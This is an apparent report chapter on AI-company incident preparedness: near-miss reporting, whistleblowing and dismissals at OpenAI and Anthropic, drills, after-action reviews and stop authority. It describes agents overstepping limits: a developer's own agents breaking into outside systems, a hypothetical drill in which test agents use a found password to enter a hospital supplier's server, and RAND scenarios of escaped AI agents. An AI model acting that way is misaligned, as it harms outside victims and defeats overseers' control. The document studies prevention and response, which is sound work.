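Aviation has the best-known scheme for reporting near misses. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

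The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, then set up a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power over them, to run it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends in a form with their name on a separate strip. NASA's analysts may phone them with questions, then send the strip back and keep no record of the name. The analysts warn airlines and the FAA about hazards and publish reports without identifying details. The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

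The FAA has also agreed not to use the reports as evidence against the people who file them. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension for anyone who can show they filed within 10 days.

This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or cases that show a person is unqualified or incompetent. People also lose it if the FAA has found them in violation within the previous five years. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. These rules make roughly the distinction that just culture requires, and because they are set before anyone reports, pilots don't have to guess how a manager will see their mistake.

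NASA's reporting system shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers when the recipient cannot punish them and they get something in return. NASA warns that the reports cannot be used to measure how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to file. No one can separate the system's effect on accidents from the effects of better aircraft, training and radar.

Aviation's reporting system would be difficult to copy for AI. Tens of thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without a name is reasonably anonymous, but perhaps a dozen people work on a particular training run, and their colleagues could identify the author from the details. A useful report might also contain technical secrets that a rival would pay for. An AI company could still copy part of the system by sending reports to an office that has no role in promotions or dismissals, and by writing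 down which mistakes it will forgive.

### What OpenAI's staff learned in 2024

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which were often worth more than everything else they owned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, and nobody knows how many warnings employees held back while the terms were in force.

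The next month, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories asked companies to drop bans on criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They argued that companies should not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed, although staff should still protect trade secrets. All four signatories who worked at OpenAI at the time withheld their names.

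Platformer complained that the group gave few details of what had gone wrong. The criticism is fair, since readers could not check the claims, but confidentiality agreements tend to make warnings vague. A former employee can safely call a company reckless, but takes a much bigger risk by describing a test it skipped.

Two former OpenAI researchers also described pressure inside the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. In an interview summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner said that he wrote a memo on the danger of foreign spies stealing OpenAI's technology, shared it with the board after a security incident, and received an official warning from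 the human resources department for doing so. OpenAI later dismissed him, and has denied that his concerns were the reason. The warning matters more for incident preparation than the disputed dismissal, because a board can't oversee safety if employees expect to be reprimanded for writing to it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three employees: Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR; Mikita Balesni, also a researcher; and Jasmine Wang, who managed safety programmes. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) repeats the initial allegation from the Journal that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

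A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's norms as they understood them. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for working with outside investigators while Korbak was working with them. Balesni was trying to arrange commitments between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, and the three say he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

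An executive had given Wang access to their email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes. If that is the whole story, OpenAI dismissed her for an honest mistake she had reported herself, which a just culture is supposed to prevent.

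OpenAI fired three safety researchers. According to Forlini, the company found a pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a public statement in which the company cites "a thorough investigation" and "clear policies". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also told reporters the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.

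Outsiders can't settle this, because an employer has good reasons not to publish evidence about individual employees, and people who have lost their jobs naturally describe their own conduct favourably. OpenAI also has a real interest in secrecy, because its training methods and model weights would help a rival company or a hostile state. Staff have criticised it for protecting this information too loosely. A company that ignored breaches by its safety staff would have trouble enforcing the same rules on anyone else.

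OpenAI says the rules were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say that nobody at the company can now tell what is allowed. They ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations, which it could do without revealing anything about the three cases. The rules would need to specify which information an employee may share with an evaluator, who can approve exceptions, and how quickly approvers must answer. During an investigation like the one in August, waiting several days for approval would encourage people to share first and ask afterwards.

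Even if OpenAI was right about all three, a remaining safety employee who hears only that it dismissed METR's contact has a reason to tell METR less. The company could reduce this effect by letting its board's Safety and Security Committee examine the evidence and state publicly whether it agrees with the decision. Any company could require such a review before dismissing someone who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with outside investigators. This would delay some justified dismissals, but the company could suspend the person's access to its systems during the review.

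### Leave, or stay and speak up?

Some employees feel able to speak up but decide it is futile. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post in which he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but believed they must build such AI first because no one else would act responsibly.

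Coxon's remarks about frankness are relevant here, although he was not reporting a particular incident and, as a researcher who trains models, was not necessarily well placed to judge how a company handles one. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express fear in private. He also gave up a lot of money to say so. Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he left his shares behind, and according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he was two months from receiving them. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-serving, and shows what a colleague with similar doubts stood to lose when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

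Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Hubinger said in the company's defence that it "is trying its best", but he also said it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

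This is much more open than the anonymous signatures of 2024, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic's staff would report a near miss. Saying that AI might kill everyone doesn't accuse any colleague or delay any launch, and the chief executive broadly agrees. An engineer who reports that a test broke a rule, and that a particular manager approved it, takes a greater risk. Amodei's reply also shows how a company can welcome criticism without changing its plans, which does little to encourage employees who keep quiet because they think speaking up is futile.

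A month after Coxon left, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, urged others to leave too. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of releasing the next model. Bengio admits there are "real reasons to continue", especially the information and resources available inside. He would like those who leave to join efforts such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. He therefore has an interest in people leaving, although he says openly that LawZero needs staff.

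Joe Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He says his former colleagues feel trapped because they fear that continuing may make them part of enormous harm, but that less careful people will replace them if they stop. He wants stricter rules requiring companies to report incidents and near misses, because outsiders can't respond to a loss of control they don't know about.

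The argument for staying is that only insiders can spot most problems in time. OpenAI's staff saw the warnings in May and June, while METR could examine the break-in only afterwards and had to rely on the company's data. Insiders can also act together. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for ways to slow automated AI development, and links the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to this growing concern. The incidents were also an obvious reason to pause, so it is hard to say how much the employees achieved.

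*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) argues that the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, though they would also have complained most effectively. If the most worried tenth of an AI company's staff resigned, its managers might receive fewer reports the next month and conclude that things had improved. But staying can also make people less outspoken. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was joining the company and said that he spoke only for himself, but he had shown the post to its communications staff before publishing it. Sharing a draft this way is an ordinary courtesy, but the habit can make people more cautious without anyone asking them to be.

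Whether an employee does more for incident preparation by staying or leaving depends on the job. An outsider can't replace a responder who can stop a run, or a researcher whose objections have changed a test. A researcher who has raised the same concern several times without getting a reasoned answer has less to lose by moving to an outside evaluator, as long as the companies keep giving evaluators access. Altman promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as a reason to limit that access.

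## How is an AI incident drill run, and do drills help?

An employee who is willing to raise a problem also needs to know whom to call, what that person may decide, and whether the command to stop a model works. A company can check these things before a real incident by running a drill, in which staff respond to an invented incident while observers record what they do. Drills are mainly meant to find faults in the company's arrangements, so one in which nothing goes wrong may have been too easy.

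### Three kinds of drill

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes three methods in its *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (2006), of which the cheapest is the tabletop exercise. A facilitator presents an invented incident to a group and asks what each person would do. Two executives may discover in the first half hour that each thought the other was responsible for telling customers. But participants only describe their actions, so someone who says "I'd pause the run" hasn't had to find the command or explain the delay to a colleague whose launch depends on it.

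In a functional exercise, staff do their actual jobs in a simulated emergency. The alert appears on a screen, the responder makes real phone calls, and some of those calls go unanswered. This requires more preparation, but it shows how long each step takes and where people hesitate.

NIST uses "test" to mean a check of a system or component against a measurable standard, in conditions as close to normal operation as possible. For example, a company can ring everyone on its emergency call list to see whether it reaches them within the time limit. An AI company can also order a real training job to stop. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says OpenAI announced in November that it can halt a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. A live test could check that figure, preferably on one of the largest jobs and on a day the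 mechanism's designers did not choose.

Such a test would cover only the last part of the response, carrying out the order. Doing that in 35 seconds helps little if the company takes hours to give the order, as OpenAI did on July 19. A company can measure that delay only with an exercise that includes the people who give the order.

Google goes furthest with live tests. In its annual company-wide programme, DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), engineers break working systems and disrupt business processes to find weaknesses. Krishnan (2012), who ran the programme, describes it in *Weathering the Unexpected*. In one type of scenario, a disaster cuts off the company's California headquarters, and staff elsewhere have to manage without the experts there. This quickly reveals which tasks depend on knowledge that only a few people have.

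Live tests can also cause the failures they are meant to prevent. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes a test in which Google's engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to see which services relied on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside Google lost access to important systems. The engineers stopped the test and tried to undo the change, but that failed, and they needed about an hour to restore access by another method. They had never tried the reversal procedure in a safe environment, and they did not follow an incident response process introduced a few weeks earlier. Google now requires engineers to test the reversal procedure before any large test of this kind.

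An AI company should run drills carefully, because stopping a large training job may waste expensive computing time, and deliberately letting a model misbehave to see whether anyone notices could create a real incident. It makes sense to start with a tabletop exercise, fix the problems it reveals, and then run a functional exercise with a harmless practice job. Engineers can test the stop command on real training jobs once they know they can restart the jobs.

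The same Google book describes a much smaller exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune. One engineer plays the person on call, and another describes a failure, often a real one, and answers questions about what the screens would show. It takes less than an hour and needs no special equipment. An AI company could do this weekly with its own old alerts.

### The steps of a drill

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes a general method for running exercises in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). FEMA uses "drill" only for practising a single task, but most of the method applies to any rehearsal.

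Planners first set an objective that observers can measure, such as "someone takes charge within 15 minutes of a severe alert" rather than "improve our readiness." They write the scenario afterwards, because it has to force players to do what the planners want to measure. They also decide what is really happening in the scenario, so that they can answer players' questions consistently.

Next the planners write a schedule of injects, which are pieces of new information such as a phone call, a log file or a question from a journalist. Beside each inject they write the response they hope to see. The timing matters because real responders rarely get all the facts at once and have to make some decisions before the most useful fact arrives.

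During the drill, a controller sends the injects and can stop the exercise. Observers note what people do and when, without helping. Everyone then holds an after-action review, a method the US Army developed in the 1970s. They compare what they expected with what happened, work out why the two differed, and decide what to change. FEMA asks organisations to record each change, who is responsible for it, and its completion date.

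### A worked example

Alder is the hypothetical company whose lone responder did not feel able to pause a training run. Suppose its leaders want to know whether this could happen again. They choose a functional exercise and schedule it for a Saturday afternoon, two days before the planned launch of a new model.

In the scenario, agents testing the new model have found a password and are using it to enter a hospital supplier's server. The players don't know this. The first alert could mean either a break-in or a badly configured test.

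Staff know a drill will happen this month but not when. The research director has agreed not to answer his phone. A second responder handles any real alerts that afternoon. Every message begins with "EXERCISE", which makes the drill less realistic but stops anyone from calling the police or pausing the wrong job. Engineers have set up a small practice job on spare machines for the players to stop. One observer sits with the responder and another with the customer support team.

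The planners prepare this schedule:

| Time | New information | Response the planners hope to see |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | A monitoring tool reports that a test agent has sent 400 requests to a computer outside the company | Someone takes charge by 14:15 |
| 14:12 | A colleague remarks that a similar alert in the spring was a configuration error | The responder asks for evidence that this one is too |
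| 14:20 | From now on, calls to the research director go to voicemail | The responder acts without him |
| 14:35 | The launch manager asks whether the tests will finish tonight, since Monday's launch depends on them | The job stays paused |
| 14:55 | A hospital supplier rings customer support to report logins from Alder's network | Support reaches the person in charge within 10 minutes |
| 15:25 | The supplier rings again and says it is about to call the police | Someone has already called back |

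At 14:04, the responder opens the alert and writes "looking into it" in the team's channel. Two colleagues see the message and assume he is in charge, but he thinks he is only investigating. After the remark about the spring, he spends ten minutes comparing the two alerts, which do look alike.

At 14:22, he calls the research director, who once told the team to "check with me first" about anything that affects the schedule. He leaves a message and tries again at 14:27. By 14:30 he has not established that the alert is false, so Alder's policy requires him to pause the job, but he doesn't. When the launch manager asks about the tests five minutes later, he says they should finish tonight.

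At 14:41, he phones the head of safety, mainly because he is uncomfortable with the answer he just gave. She takes charge and reads the logs. At 14:47, she orders the pause, and the practice job stops 50 seconds later.

The supplier's call at 14:55 goes to a support employee, who has a procedure for complaints. He opens a ticket and promises a reply within two working days, which would be Tuesday, the day after the launch. When the supplier calls again, the employee asks his supervisor for help, and the supervisor spends several minutes looking for the right phone number. The head of safety hears about the call at 15:38 and immediately connects it with the alert. A company lawyer wants to check her wording, so she doesn't reach the supplier until 15:56. She says that Alder's agents may be responsible and explains which connections to block. The controller ends the drill at 16:00.

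The observers' notes give three results:

| Measure | From | To | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to an owner | First alert | A named person accepts charge | 15 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Time to a stop decision | First alert | Someone orders the pause | 30 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Time to outside notice | The supplier's first call | Alder gives the supplier useful information | 30 minutes | 61 minutes |

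The first two delays have largely the same cause. Once somebody was in charge, the decision took only six minutes, and the machines stopped in less than one. So Alder would gain little from a faster stop command or more training in reading logs.

The review starts ten minutes later. The facilitator asks the most junior people to speak first, because they might hesitate to contradict an executive's account. The responder says he thought he needed the research director's approval. The director, who has joined by phone, is surprised. He remembers giving that instruction for ordinary scheduling changes and had not thought about alerts.

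Alder records that staff had received two incompatible instructions. If it had recorded only that the responder failed to follow the policy, and reminded all staff to read it, the director's instruction would have stayed in place and the next responder would have faced the same conflict. Alder makes two changes. The director withdraws his instruction in writing that evening. The manager of the monitoring system has until Friday of the following week to change the alert message so that it names the person in charge and tells them they may pause the job without asking anyone. If nobody has shown within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the system will page the head of safety.

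The manager cannot close the item by reporting that the software works. Three weeks later, the planners repeat the first half hour with a different responder, who gets no warning. She takes charge after nine minutes and pauses the practice job after 26 minutes. This is encouraging, but she had probably heard about the first drill, so Alder should repeat the exercise with several more people before relying on the result.

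As a separate fix, support desk staff need a short list of phrases, such as "your agents" or "logins from your network", that require an immediate call to the safety team. A review focused on the engineers would have missed this. A real AI company with very good security staff could have the same gap, because an outsider who has just found an intruder doesn't know their phone numbers.

### What AI exercises have found

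The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the government's first joint exercise with AI companies in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that more than 50 experts spent four hours on an invented cyberattack involving an AI system. OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir also took part. CISA kept the scenario secret, as is usual. An official said the exercise had helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact at each other's organizations when an AI incident happens.

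Drills are good at finding this kind of thing, though it may seem a small gain from four hours of so many experts' time. CISA used the lessons in its playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, published in January 2025. However, the exercise dealt with an attack on an AI system, whereas two years later the attackers were a developer's own agents.

RAND, a US research organisation, has run the largest published series of AI exercises, which it calls "Day After" exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing senior US officials who must advise the president. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and a facilitator leads the discussion. In a second round the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players reconsider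 their advice. Notetakers record which questions the players could not answer and what they wished they had prepared. RAND then compares the notes from several groups. The players need no preparation, so RAND can easily repeat an exercise with different people.

Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times in 2025. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading around the world. The players' advice in the first round depended on whom they suspected. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but they wanted China's help with containment if an AI agent had escaped, and they thought doing both would be very hard. Some therefore looked for steps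 that would be right whatever the cause, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

AI companies can use that idea, since a responder can pause a test without knowing whether a bug, an intruder or the model itself caused the problem. The exercise gives developers another reason to check their own agents quickly after an attack, because victims and governments may prepare for the wrong opponent until the developer responsible identifies itself.

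The finding about attribution is not very surprising, however, because RAND wrote a scenario in which the attacker's identity was the main mystery. Also, in three of the four runs, most players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations rather than experienced decision-makers.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changes the biological threat or only makes existing threats worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important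 need. An infection may already have spread widely by the time officials can debate a response.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues held three exercises with officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government had funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, another developer released an equally capable model whose weights anyone could download, so the government could no longer limit the attacks by pressuring one company.

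The officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, and they debated what they were facing during time they could have spent responding. OpenAI's on-call staff had no similar threshold on June 27. The officials also depended on the developer for information about its model's risks. Besides meeting any legal duty to report, a company could prepare for that by deciding which facts it would give a government in the first hours and who may release them.

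The US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise in April 2026 with executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, they discussed how AI agents could protect military networks during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. The executives may have learned something useful about cyberattacks, but they did not rehearse what their own companies would do if one of their models caused harm.

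All these exercises are better at generating ideas than at measuring performance. RAND's method, for example, collects players' judgements and wishes, so it can show that a group of officials wanted a response plan, but not how quickly they would act with one.

### What AI companies rehearse

Much less is publicly known about companies' own drills. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately rehearsed the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expect a major event within six to 12 months.

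An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company holds preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". The spokesperson added that OpenAI does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Curi describes planning that is mostly political. The executives expect the public and Congress to turn against AI after a disaster, and they are mainly trying to educate members of Congress beforehand. This has some safety value because legislators who understand the technology may make better decisions in a crisis. But the scenario the executives plan for starts after the harm has occurred. An executive could attend every session without learning whether the weekend responder can stop a model. OpenAI's statement is broader and may cover containment, though the word "discuss" suggests tabletop exercises. Neither company has to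 describe its drills to a reporter, so the article doesn't show that they never practise containment.

OpenAI once had a written plan for regular safety drills. Under its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that advises leaders on severe risks, would call for drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. OpenAI wanted the drills to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to check whether its default responses would survive "the pressures of our business or our culture". The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, would manage the drills.

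A drill should test how leaders make decisions under the kind of pressure that executives faced when they reportedly put release dates ahead of two employees' worries about monitoring.

The next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), no longer includes the commitment. Its list of changes includes the item "Deprioritize safety drills", and the document does not mention drills anywhere else. OpenAI explained that it was moving to continuously red-teaming its safeguards (attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses) and assessing how well they work, which it considered a more durable approach.

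There is a reasonable case for this change. A company that releases new models every few months may learn little from a drill it designed for last year's model. Red-teamers can try thousands of attacks in the time it takes to plan one drill, and their results are easier to count than a drill's. If a safeguard blocks an attack, nobody has to respond to it.

But red-teaming mostly tests the safeguards, while a drill tests what people do after a safeguard fails or raises an alarm. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on June 27, and the problems came afterwards. As one possible way to assess human oversight, OpenAI's 2025 framework lists studies showing that people reliably understand an alert and act on it "before significant harm occurred". Such a study would be very close to a functional exercise, but OpenAI does not commit to running one.

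No one can say whether yearly drills would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI might have used them to rehearse for a different danger, such as a user trying to make a biological weapon. But almost any exercise that began with an ambiguous alert would have given staff practice in asking who else needed to know.

The 2025 version was still in use after the break-in. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which classed a new model as having critical hacking abilities, still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and it could use the rewrite to restore the yearly minimum. It could also include that minimum in the separate framework it is developing for training runs. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have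 to produce structured safety documentation before they continue certain kinds of advanced training. The date and results of the last stop drill would fit well in that documentation.

OpenAI would also need to decide who runs the drills. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in late July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Either way, when several teams share a drill, it can easily go unscheduled.

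### Evidence that practice works

The best evidence is about the discussion afterwards, called a debrief or after-action review. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants, in medicine and other fields. People and teams who held a debrief performed better than those who did not, by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average person or team with a debrief did better than about 75% of those without one. The debriefs lasted only about 18 minutes on average.

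Keiser and Arthur (2021) found a slightly larger effect in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief) and Factors That Influence Its Effectiveness*. Across 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, the average effect was 0.79. That would put the average participant who had a review ahead of about 79% of those who didn't.

These effects are large for an activity that takes so few resources, and two reviews published eight years apart found similar results. But the effects may overstate what an AI company would gain. Many of the studies used training tasks that people repeated soon afterwards, while the lessons were fresh. A responder may wait two years between severe incidents, and the second may be nothing like the first. Researchers are also more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which tends to inflate averages.

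The studies compare people who discussed their performance with people who did not, so they support reviewing any experience, whether or not it was a drill. An AI company could start tomorrow by holding a 20-minute review of every serious false alarm. If OpenAI had held such a review on Monday, June 29, somebody might have asked about the message board 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face.

Evidence that drills themselves prevent harm is harder to find, because most disasters are too rare to show whether drills reduce them. Childbirth is an exception. In about one birth in 50 at Southmead Hospital in Bristol, England, the baby's shoulder became stuck after the head had emerged. When this happens, staff have a few minutes to free the baby, and pulling too hard can damage the nerves of its arm. The hospital made all its maternity staff practise on a mannequin every year. *Improving Neonatal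 Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training* (Draycott, Crofts and colleagues, 2008) compared births before and after this change, and found that the proportion of these babies who were injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%.

The study had no comparison hospital, so other improvements in care may have contributed to the fall. Some other hospitals have introduced similar training without the same success. But the fall is large, and counting milder cases does not explain it, because staff recorded the emergency about equally often in both periods.

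AI companies may not get similar results, because the midwives practised a known sequence of physical actions for a problem that always takes much the same form. The most similar parts of an AI incident response are routine tasks, such as finding the stop command, reaching the next person on the list and cancelling an agent's passwords. Practice probably helps a good deal with these, but it may help less with deciding whether a strange pattern in an agent's behaviour matters.

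Large emergency exercises resemble an AI incident more closely, but the research on them is weaker. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017) reviewed 64 studies in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* Participants generally reported knowing more and feeling more confident afterwards, but few studies could show that organisations then handled real emergencies better. Participants' confidence is weak evidence of better performance, because an easy exercise can make people confident in a plan that doesn't work.

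There is no evidence on whether drills improve outcomes at AI companies. No one has compared incidents at companies that do and do not hold drills, and there are too few leading developers for a convincing comparison. Still, if several companies timed the same exercise twice a year and published the results, outsiders could see whether responses became faster and whether the improvement lasted when staff changed.

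### When a drill becomes theatre

A drill can reveal a serious fault that then goes unfixed. In May 2016, the emergency services in Manchester, England, rehearsed a terrorist attack in an exercise called Winchester Accord. The police duty officer, who had to direct the first response from a control room, was overloaded, and the police were slow to pass information to the other services. On May 22, 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The duty officer was again overloaded, and he did not tell the fire and ambulance services that he had declared a suspected marauding terrorist attack. Fire crews reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion. The public inquiry criticised the police for not fixing a weakness they had known about before the attack.

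The Manchester planners' realistic exercise found the right problem. The failure came afterwards, in the routine work of changing one person's list of duties and checking that the change was enough. An AI company has the same weakness if a single on-call responder must investigate an alert, stop the agents, inform executives and answer a victim's call.

Other drills are set up in ways that keep them from exposing problems. The organisers announce the date weeks ahead, put their most experienced people on shift, and choose an incident that the existing plan handles well. Senior executives send deputies, so nobody learns how the executives behave when a launch is at stake. These choices are understandable, because the manager in charge may look bad if the drill goes wrong. But the company can then show its board or a regulator a record of successful drills, which may be worse than no record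 if it persuades them to stop asking questions.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organisations facing dangers they have little experience of often write plans that mainly reassure other people. He calls these plans "fantasy documents", and his examples include plans for cleaning up a huge oil spill. AI companies are at particular risk of writing such plans because they have had few severe incidents to check them against. A scenario that seems realistic to its author may leave out what turns out to matter most.

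Frequent unannounced drills tire staff, and responders who have dealt with several of them may assume that the next real alert is also a drill. Instead of making every drill a surprise, it is better to have someone outside the responding teams write the scenario, require at least one senior executive to play their own role, and run the drill with whichever responders are on the regular weekend shift.

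A board member can check whether drills have any effect by asking for a list of the faults found in the last two drills, with who was responsible for fixing each one, the deadline, and the result of the repeat test. If the list is empty, the drills were probably too easy. If the same fault appears in both drills, the company learned about a danger and did not fix it.

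## Who can stop a launch or a training run, and do they?

In the drill at Alder, the responder had written permission to pause the job, but he rang his director first. Such permission is called stop authority, the power of a person or team to halt work they judge unsafe without prior approval. A company can grant it in one sentence of a policy, but whether staff use it depends on what happens in the minutes after someone has a doubt, as Toyota's assembly lines and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig show.

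### The cord and the rig

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a fault, such as a bolt that won't tighten, pulls a cord or presses a button. A sign lights up, a tune plays and a team leader walks over, while the car keeps moving towards the end of that workstation. If the leader solves the problem before the car gets there, usually within a minute, the line carries on. Otherwise it stops. At a Toyota plant in Kentucky, a typical worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and about one of those pulls stopped the line, according to Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study, *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.*

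The line stops unless somebody resolves the worker's doubt in time. The worker doesn't have to be sure that anything is wrong or persuade anyone.

Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, also allowed every worker to stop a job that seemed unsafe. On the evening of the 2010 explosion, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back oil and gas. If the well was sealed, the pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero after they released it, but it kept climbing back, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch. An experienced member of the drilling crew attributed this to a harmless "bladder effect". A second pipe showed no flow, and BP's managers on the rig accepted the test as a success less than two hours before the explosion.

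The presidential commission on the disaster found in *Deep Water* (2011) that neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for running this test or interpreting its results. With no written description of a failed test, a worker who wanted to stop the job would have had to refute a more experienced colleague's explanation. The well was also almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. Unlike at Toyota, work on the rig could continue while a doubt was unresolved.

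Toyota's task is also easier. A loose bolt is easy to see, a stopped line costs little, and workers are used to pulling the cord because they do it every day. An alert about an AI agent is more like the pressure reading on the rig, because it is technical and ambiguous and acting on it may be expensive. An AI company that copies only the right to pull the cord, without Toyota's rule that the line stops when time runs out, will probably get the same result as Transocean.

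### Who advises and who decides

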